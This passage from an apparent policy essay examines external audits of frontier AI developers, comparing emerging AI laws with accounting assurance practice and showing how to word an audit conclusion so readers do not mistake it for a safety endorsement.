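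The auditors have no deadline. If a company introduces a control on January 31, it won't have six months of records until the end of July. Before then, an auditor could report on the control's design, or on its operation over a short period. The accord therefore probably won't produce strong evidence in early 2027.

The September accord asks an outsider to assess the controls, but the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to hiring an external auditor "to monitor model safety". Monitoring is part of running a company, so an outsider who watches Larch's models every day and raises the alarm becomes one of Larch's controls, and somebody else should check whether that control works.

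Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", as Duball reported. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but sees unanswered questions. The accord's strongest feature may be the board committee, because an auditor who reports to independent directors depends less on the managers whose work she checks.

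### What laws and codes require

Several governments have passed laws or adopted codes that are relevant to audits of AI developers. The table's entries on the 2026 state laws are based on *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a summary by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of those laws.

| Measure | Outside check | Criteria | Level of assurance |
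|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (2025) | No audit required | The developer's own published framework | None named |
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | No audit required | The developer's own published framework | None named |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Yearly independent audit of frontier developers | The developer's safety protocols and its duties under the law | None mentioned in the summary |
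| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Rules for auditors, not a duty to be audited | Working groups will develop standards | None mentioned in the summary |
| Virginia, HB 797 (2026) | None yet, as it orders a study of licensing auditors | None yet | None mentioned in the summary |
| EU, General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) | Independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | The code and the company's own framework | None named |
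| UK, assurance roadmap (2025) | None required | None set | None named |

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, while public bodies get the power to check.

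SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is complying with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If Larch writes that it ran every required test and an investigator finds that it skipped one, Larch may have broken the law, even if the model was harmless. A careful company might hire an auditor before publishing such a claim, partly because a clean report would help show good faith. But a developer can also protect itself by promising less or by writing more vaguely, and an auditor can hardly check a promise to test "as appropriate".

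New York's RAISE Act follows a similar model, with a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents. Illinois went further by requiring yearly audits, with rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publishing results. Without a stated level of assurance, though, "audit" could mean anything from a few interviews to an examination. A regulator could fix this fairly easily by requiring reasonable assurance on whether the developer followed its framework.

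California's two newer laws deal with auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene groups to develop standards and procedures, and under AB 1405, nobody may offer or carry out an AI audit without registering. The PCAOB's experience with FTX's auditor suggests that registration is much more useful if somebody also inspects the auditors' work.

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that pose "systemic risk", signatories agree to independent outside evaluations unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is realistic in a field with few evaluators, but it means that a shortage leads to less checking instead of a later release.

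The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for the UK's AI assurance industry, counted more than 524 companies in the market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It suggested that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. These figures describe the market's size and are no evidence of the quality of the assurance sold.

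### Whether to require audits before standards exist

The first argument for waiting is that the science of assessing AI systems is still immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supports outside assessment in principle because it can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. In *The trust problem with AI*, CPABC, the professional body for accountants in British Columbia, noted that clear and consistent criteria for auditing AI systems were still emerging.

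A mandate without criteria could also attract the wrong auditors. Suppose a law requires Larch to obtain an audit opinion that its models are safe. An accounting firm that follows ISAE 3000 would have to decline because no suitable criteria exist. Larch would then hire somebody less careful, and the public would get a worse report than if the law had not required one.

Rules can also become fixed too early. Ziosi writes that acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. If Illinois had written a list of required tests in 2024, developers might still be paying auditors today to check that they had run those tests. Desai adds that an expensive process could exclude smaller companies, though this is less of a problem under laws that apply only to the largest developers.

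The best argument for starting now is that standards usually grow out of practice. In 1933, when auditors had few formal standards, the United States began requiring audited accounts from companies selling securities to the public. Five years later, investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of inventory and customer debts. Its auditors had followed the usual practice of the time, which did not require them to count the inventory or write to the customers. The profession made both checks standard in 1939.

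That history supports both sides. Compulsory audits exposed what was missing from the standards, but for several years investors relied on opinions from auditors who weren't required to look in the warehouse. A similar delay could do much more harm with AI if a government relaxed its own precautions because a developer had passed an audit.

Waiting also leaves the choice of standards to developers for longer. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body might write good standards, but outsiders could challenge them more effectively if they already had their own audit results.

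Most of the arguments for waiting apply to opinions on whether a model is safe, and they are much weaker for claims about a developer's practices. Illinois can check whether Larch ran the tests it had promised, kept its filters on and got the signatures it needed without knowing how to detect a model's hidden aims. Governments can sensibly require audits of practice now, with reasonable assurance on specific written commitments, and wait to require opinions on overall risk until there are criteria for them.

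The main danger of this approach is that it rewards weak promises. Suppose Larch promises 20 tests before each release and misses one, while a competitor promises two easy tests and runs both. The competitor gets the cleaner report. A regulator can limit this by listing topics that every policy must cover and requiring auditors to attach the policy to their reports. Customers could then see that Larch ran 19 tests and its competitor ran two.

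## How readers misread assurance and how to word a conclusion

A customer who learns that Larch ran 19 of its 20 promised tests may wrongly conclude that an auditor found Larch's model safe. Accountants have dealt with this kind of mistake for decades, and they use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between the assurance readers think a report gives and the assurance it actually gives.

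### What people expect of auditors

Researchers usually measure a slightly wider gap, between what the public expects of auditors and how well it thinks they perform. Brenda Porter asked people in New Zealand, including auditors, financial analysts, lawyers and members of the general public, about 30 possible duties of an auditor. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of almost 50 years of research, gives the breakdown she published in 1993.

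| Part of the gap | Share | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| People reasonably expect a duty that the standards don't impose | 50% | Better standards |
| People expect something unreasonable | 34% | Better explanations |
| People think auditors perform their existing duties badly | 16% | Better work, or better evidence of it |

On these figures, clearer wording could close only about a third of the gap. Half of it came from people expecting work that auditors could reasonably have done. In 1937, an American investor who assumed that auditors counted a company's inventory was wrong about the rules, but two years later the profession made the count standard. Someone who assumes that an AI evaluator has looked at the models a developer uses internally may also be expecting a reasonable check that is not yet standard.

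The shares differ between countries. A 2017 Libyan study found almost the same split as Porter, but Porter and Gowthorpe's comparison of Britain with New Zealand found that unreasonable expectations were the main component in Britain. The 16 percent also measures people's opinion of auditors, and most people have never watched an audit. Inspectors' findings are much better evidence of how well auditors work.

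Quick's review also covers surveys of particular beliefs. In an American survey from 1994, 47 percent of investors wanted absolute assurance that accounts contained no material errors, and 71 percent wanted it for fraud, though no auditor can give absolute assurance. A 2012 study found that many investors, including professionals, believed auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they had not. Such mistakes may also do harm, since Iranian bank loan officers with a larger expectation gap made worse lending decisions. Knowledge of accounting narrowed the gap, but experience did not.

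Readers don't always expect too much. In an Australian study of reports on financial forecasts, auditors thought the forecasts were more reliable than users did.

### Whether readers notice the level of assurance

In 1997, international standard-setters proposed that accountants describe their work and let readers infer how much assurance it gave. *Understanding assurance services reports* (Roebuck, Simnett and Ho, 2000) tested this idea on shareholders, using reports that described either more or less work. The amount of work described did not affect how much assurance the shareholders thought a report gave, but they thought reports on past information gave more assurance than reports on the future.

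A limited assurance report must summarize the work performed. That summary is the best guide to the report's strength for readers who know what thorough work looks like, but most probably don't.

Changing the form of the conclusion seems to help more. *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance* (Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett, 2003) compared four ways of reporting moderate assurance with a traditional high-assurance report. The 792 shareholders generally saw that all four gave less assurance. The only significant difference among the four was that an opinion on the procedures seemed to give more assurance than a positive conclusion with a paragraph about limitations. The accountants' double negative, "nothing came to our attention", did not differ significantly from the other three.

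Low and Boo (2012) tested a simpler remedy in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*. They added sentences comparing the amount of evidence and the level of assurance in the two kinds of engagement, and varied which reports contained them.

| Reports with the comparison | Who could tell limited from reasonable assurance |
|---|---|
| Neither | Nobody |
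| Limited assurance only, the rule at the time | Only readers who knew more about assurance |
| Both | Both groups, and more clearly |

A reader who sees only one report has nothing to compare it with, so the report has to include a comparison. Even a sentence or two of comparison helps the reader a great deal.

Even readers who notice the difference between limited and reasonable assurance may underestimate it. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed the same disclosure about a company's water use to experienced auditors and to MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Half of each group saw it with limited assurance and half with reasonable assurance. The students were less confident in the disclosure when it had limited assurance, but still significantly more confident than the auditors. With reasonable assurance, there was no such gap.

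The experiment treats the auditors' level of confidence as correct. Auditors may have too little confidence in limited assurance, but they know how little testing it can involve. KPMG, which sells both levels of assurance, helped to fund the study. The result still matters because most large American companies that buy assurance on their sustainability reports choose limited assurance.

Adding explanations to an audit report may not correct how readers understand it. Gold, Gronewold and Pott (2012), in *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap*, gave German auditors and users of accounts either a bare audit opinion or one with the explanations that the international standard required. The explanations did not narrow the gap between the two groups' views. Users and auditors still disagreed about auditors' responsibilities, though they largely agreed about management's responsibilities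 and the reliability of the accounts.

A longer audit report can raise readers' expectations about matters it doesn't cover, as happened with MBA students in a 1991 British experiment that Quick describes. Gold and colleagues studied beliefs about responsibilities, while Low and Boo studied levels of assurance, so their results don't conflict. Together, the results suggest that a short comparison in the right place is better than another page of general explanation.

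### What labels do to trust in AI

People who use AI products are more likely to see a certification label than an assurance report. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Survey respondents rated their trust in imaginary AI systems from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same systems again as if the systems had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, such as recommending music.

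The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, service reliability and fair treatment of users. Interviewees noticed that it left out accuracy, and some worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Yet 71 percent of survey respondents said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision. Because the label doesn't cover accuracy, it gives a hospital patient no reason to trust a system's diagnosis more, though she might reasonably trust the system more with her records.

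Part of the increase may come from the method. The same people gave both ratings, with no comparison group, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The interviews also suggest that people misunderstand what labels cover. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said the label's meaning of "security" roughly matched their own, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction".

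Later studies disagree about whether labels raise trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), which reports three studies, found that a simple label increased people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. It also reduced their trust in systems without a label, which could be unfair to a developer that has not applied for one. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect, but that people trusted a system more if they trusted the institution that issued its seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but they also understood these seals least.

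Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. Some had a human adviser, and the rest had software that came with either no quality assurance, a certificate, or, stronger still, a mathematical proof that it took their investment preferences into account. The level of quality assurance had almost no effect on trust, but trust changed substantially once participants learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

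A careful investor would do nearly the opposite, because one good or bad investment may be luck, while a proof covers every customer the software might meet. The proof applies only to the property proved, however. Experts should therefore not assume that stronger evidence will persuade the public more, or that a persuasive label has strong evidence behind it.

It is also unclear whether people care who did the checking. Scharowski's interviewees wanted an independent body to award the label, but *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found mixed preferences between outside certification and companies certifying themselves.

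None of these experiments tested people reading an AI system card, a safety case or an evaluator's review, and nobody seems to have published one that did, so the available evidence is indirect. A journalist or civil servant may read a long system card more carefully than a shopper reads a label, or may read only the summary.

### Five ways to misread a report on AI

The AI cases below are from 2025 and 2026. In two of them, a company drew or published a conclusion that went further than the evidence supported. The others show how easily a reader could make the same mistake, but nobody has counted how many readers did.

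People often treat "we found no evidence" as "we showed that there is none". Anthropic did this on a small scale when it counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", as METR pointed out. A missing answer isn't evidence either way. It was also wrong to assume that Anthropic's July 2026 list of three cybersecurity incidents was complete, because a wider search later found a fourth.

To avoid this misreading, an assessor should state how likely the search was to find the problem, because "no evidence found" can be true whether the test was weak or strong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain flaw, and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test would catch the flaw half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 11 percent. If it would catch the flaw nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

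Readers can also mistake a test of one product for a test of the whole company. During the months when Anthropic's biological weapons filters failed to run on its contractors' conversations, an outsider could have tested the filters on the public product, found that they worked and reported this accurately. A reader who concluded from the report that Anthropic filtered all use of its models would have been wrong. Readers can make a similar mistake with system cards, because some put an outside tester's observations next to the developer's own results. Investors who think auditors have checked a whole annual report could easily think the outside tester has checked the whole system card.

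A respected assessor's name can lead readers to believe more than its work supports. Fieldguide, for example, used Schellman's certification against one standard, AIUC-1, to claim that its AI agents operate safely in high-stakes work. Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal works best when readers already trust the issuer, which suggests why a company would want to overstate what a certification covers. An assessor can make such overstatement harder by naming the claim it checked in the same sentence as its own name, and by adding that it does not endorse the product.

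An old report is easy to mistake for a current one when the product keeps its name. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filters in August 2026, so a report on them from June would have been out of date, though customers were still using "Fable 5". OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, a vendor's summary of interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users, reports that the lay users preferred yearly checks while the experts preferred checks tied to updates. The experts are right about a product that changes this often. A report should name the version and state which changes would make it invalid, because a date alone gives customers little evidence of whether the product has changed.

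The last misreading, taking agreement with a company's conclusion as endorsement of its argument, is the hardest to avoid in a headline. "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate for METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, but would leave out METR's criticism of the argument. A government deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next risk report needs to know about the criticism more than the agreement. An assessor who agrees about the risk but criticizes the argument should give two conclusions equal prominence, one on the level of risk and one on whether the company's argument supports it.

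### How companies encourage the mistake

Readers often hear about an assurance report from the company that paid for it. After FTX collapsed, some crypto companies described their proof-of-reserves reports as equal to audited accounts, or even more "precise". SEC staff called this a red flag in a 2023 public bulletin, *Investors in the Crypto Asset Markets Should Exercise Caution*. They gave "GAAP audit" (GAAP is the American set of accounting rules) and "Valuation Audit" as examples of misleading names, and warned that companies add to the confusion by boasting of "successful" audits.

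The staff also gave investors a way to check. An audit report on an American public company must be titled "Report of Independent Registered Public Accounting Firm" and state clearly whether the auditor followed PCAOB standards. Calling a document an "audit report" or "attestation report" is not enough. Readers of AI reports cannot check this way because the field has no agreed title or standard to look for.

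Paul Munter, then the SEC's chief accountant, addressed the accountants themselves in *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* (2023). He advised them to consider several steps:

- Before taking the job, find out whether the client has misdescribed such work in the past.
- Put limits in the contract on how the client may describe the work, including its use of words such as "audit" and "PCAOB standards".
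- If the client misleads the public anyway, make a "noisy withdrawal", which means leaving the engagement and disowning the client's statements in public.
- If that is not sufficient, inform the SEC.

Munter argued that investors might reasonably assume an accounting firm would speak up if a client passed off the firm's report as an audit. Doing so would cost the firm little, and investors could lose a great deal if it stayed silent. He also warned that a firm could face legal liability if it knowingly or recklessly gave substantial help to a client's securities fraud. Munter's statement gives the views of SEC staff and has no legal force, and the liability depends on whether securities law covers the asset.

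Leaving quietly does much less good than publicly correcting the client's sentence. Armanino, like Mazars, was an accounting firm that reported on reserves, and both stopped working for crypto clients in December 2022, according to Blockworks' *Crypto auditors risk suspension over misleading claims*. Mazars explained its reasons, but people still became suspicious about the coins when its Binance report disappeared. An assessor would do better to correct the sentence first and leave the report online, so that readers can compare the two. It can still withdraw if the client repeats the claim.

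AI evaluators could follow most of this advice, although Munter wrote it for accounting firms. METR has already done something similar by stating publicly that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to leave a flattering statement uncorrected. The contract should therefore give the evaluator the right to publish a correction and forbid the developer from ending its access in response.

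Governments can also overstate an auditor's work. The White House spoke of an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", and many people who hear that will expect the auditor to raise the alarm if a model becomes dangerous. The accord calls only for an assessment of controls.

### Rewriting a press sentence

Suppose Larch hires Wray, an imaginary assurance firm, to check its two published results, the score of 62 percent and the 100 failed attempts at a dangerous task. Wray finds that Larch reported both accurately. Larch's press office then writes:

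> Independent auditors at Wray have verified that Larch's AI can't help anyone build a biological weapon.

| Words | What a reader may think | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent auditors" | Wray decided what to test | Larch chose both tests and paid Wray |
| "have verified" | Wray proved it, and it is still true | Wray gave an opinion on October 30 about tests from earlier that month |
| "Larch's AI" | Everything Larch makes | One version of one model |
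| "can't help" | Wray ruled out every kind of help | Wray checked a written test and 100 attempts at one task |
| "anyone" | Experts and well-funded groups too | Larch's own testers made the attempts |

Wray can't repair this sentence by adding "to the best of our knowledge", because its main claim is one that Wray never examined. It has to start again from the work:

> In our opinion, Larch has accurately reported two results for version 4.1 of its model, in all material respects. The model answered 62 percent of 500 laboratory questions correctly and failed all 100 attempts at one dangerous task. Larch ran both tests from October 5 to 16, 2026, with the model's filters turned off. Our opinion gives reasonable assurance, as a financial audit does, but only about these two results. A review would have involved less testing and given only limited assurance. We give no assurance that the model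 is safe or that it cannot help someone make a weapon. The results leave important doubts, because the margin of error on the first runs from about 58 to 66 percent, which includes Larch's own danger threshold of 65 percent, and the 100 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 3 percent, even if each attempt was independent. We had the complete logs and access to the model's weights, and we confirmed that Larch had tested the version its customers were using on October 30. We reran the 500 questions, had a biologist mark 50 answers again, and read the records of all 100 attempts. Larch paid us a fixed fee and chose the tests. It removed the description of the dangerous task from this report, but we read that description before reaching our opinion. We did not examine Larch's other models, its filters, the security of its weights, or whether these were the right tests. We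 signed this opinion on October 30, 2026. It does not apply to any later version of the model, and nobody should rely on it after January 28, 2027.

The rewrite is much longer, and Gold and colleagues' experiment gives good reason to doubt that most people would absorb all of it. Wray has therefore addressed the most likely misreading, that the model is safe, straight after the opinion. It has also included the kind of comparison that helped readers in Low and Boo's experiment.

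Wray could not open with an opinion if it had carried out only a review or a list of agreed checks. After a review, it should also state that it did much less work than an examination requires and so had a greater chance of missing an error.

Journalists and press officers will shorten whatever Wray writes, so Wray should write the short version too:

> Wray confirmed two test results that Larch reported for version 4.1 of its model in October 2026. Wray did not assess whether the model is safe.

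Following Munter's advice, the contract could require Larch to use these two sentences, unchanged, whenever it mentions Wray in public.

Wray can also test the wording before publication by showing the short version to 20 people outside the field and asking them whether Wray found the model safe. If one reader in ten would wrongly answer yes, there is about an 88 percent chance that at least one of the 20 will, and Wray can ask that person which words misled them.
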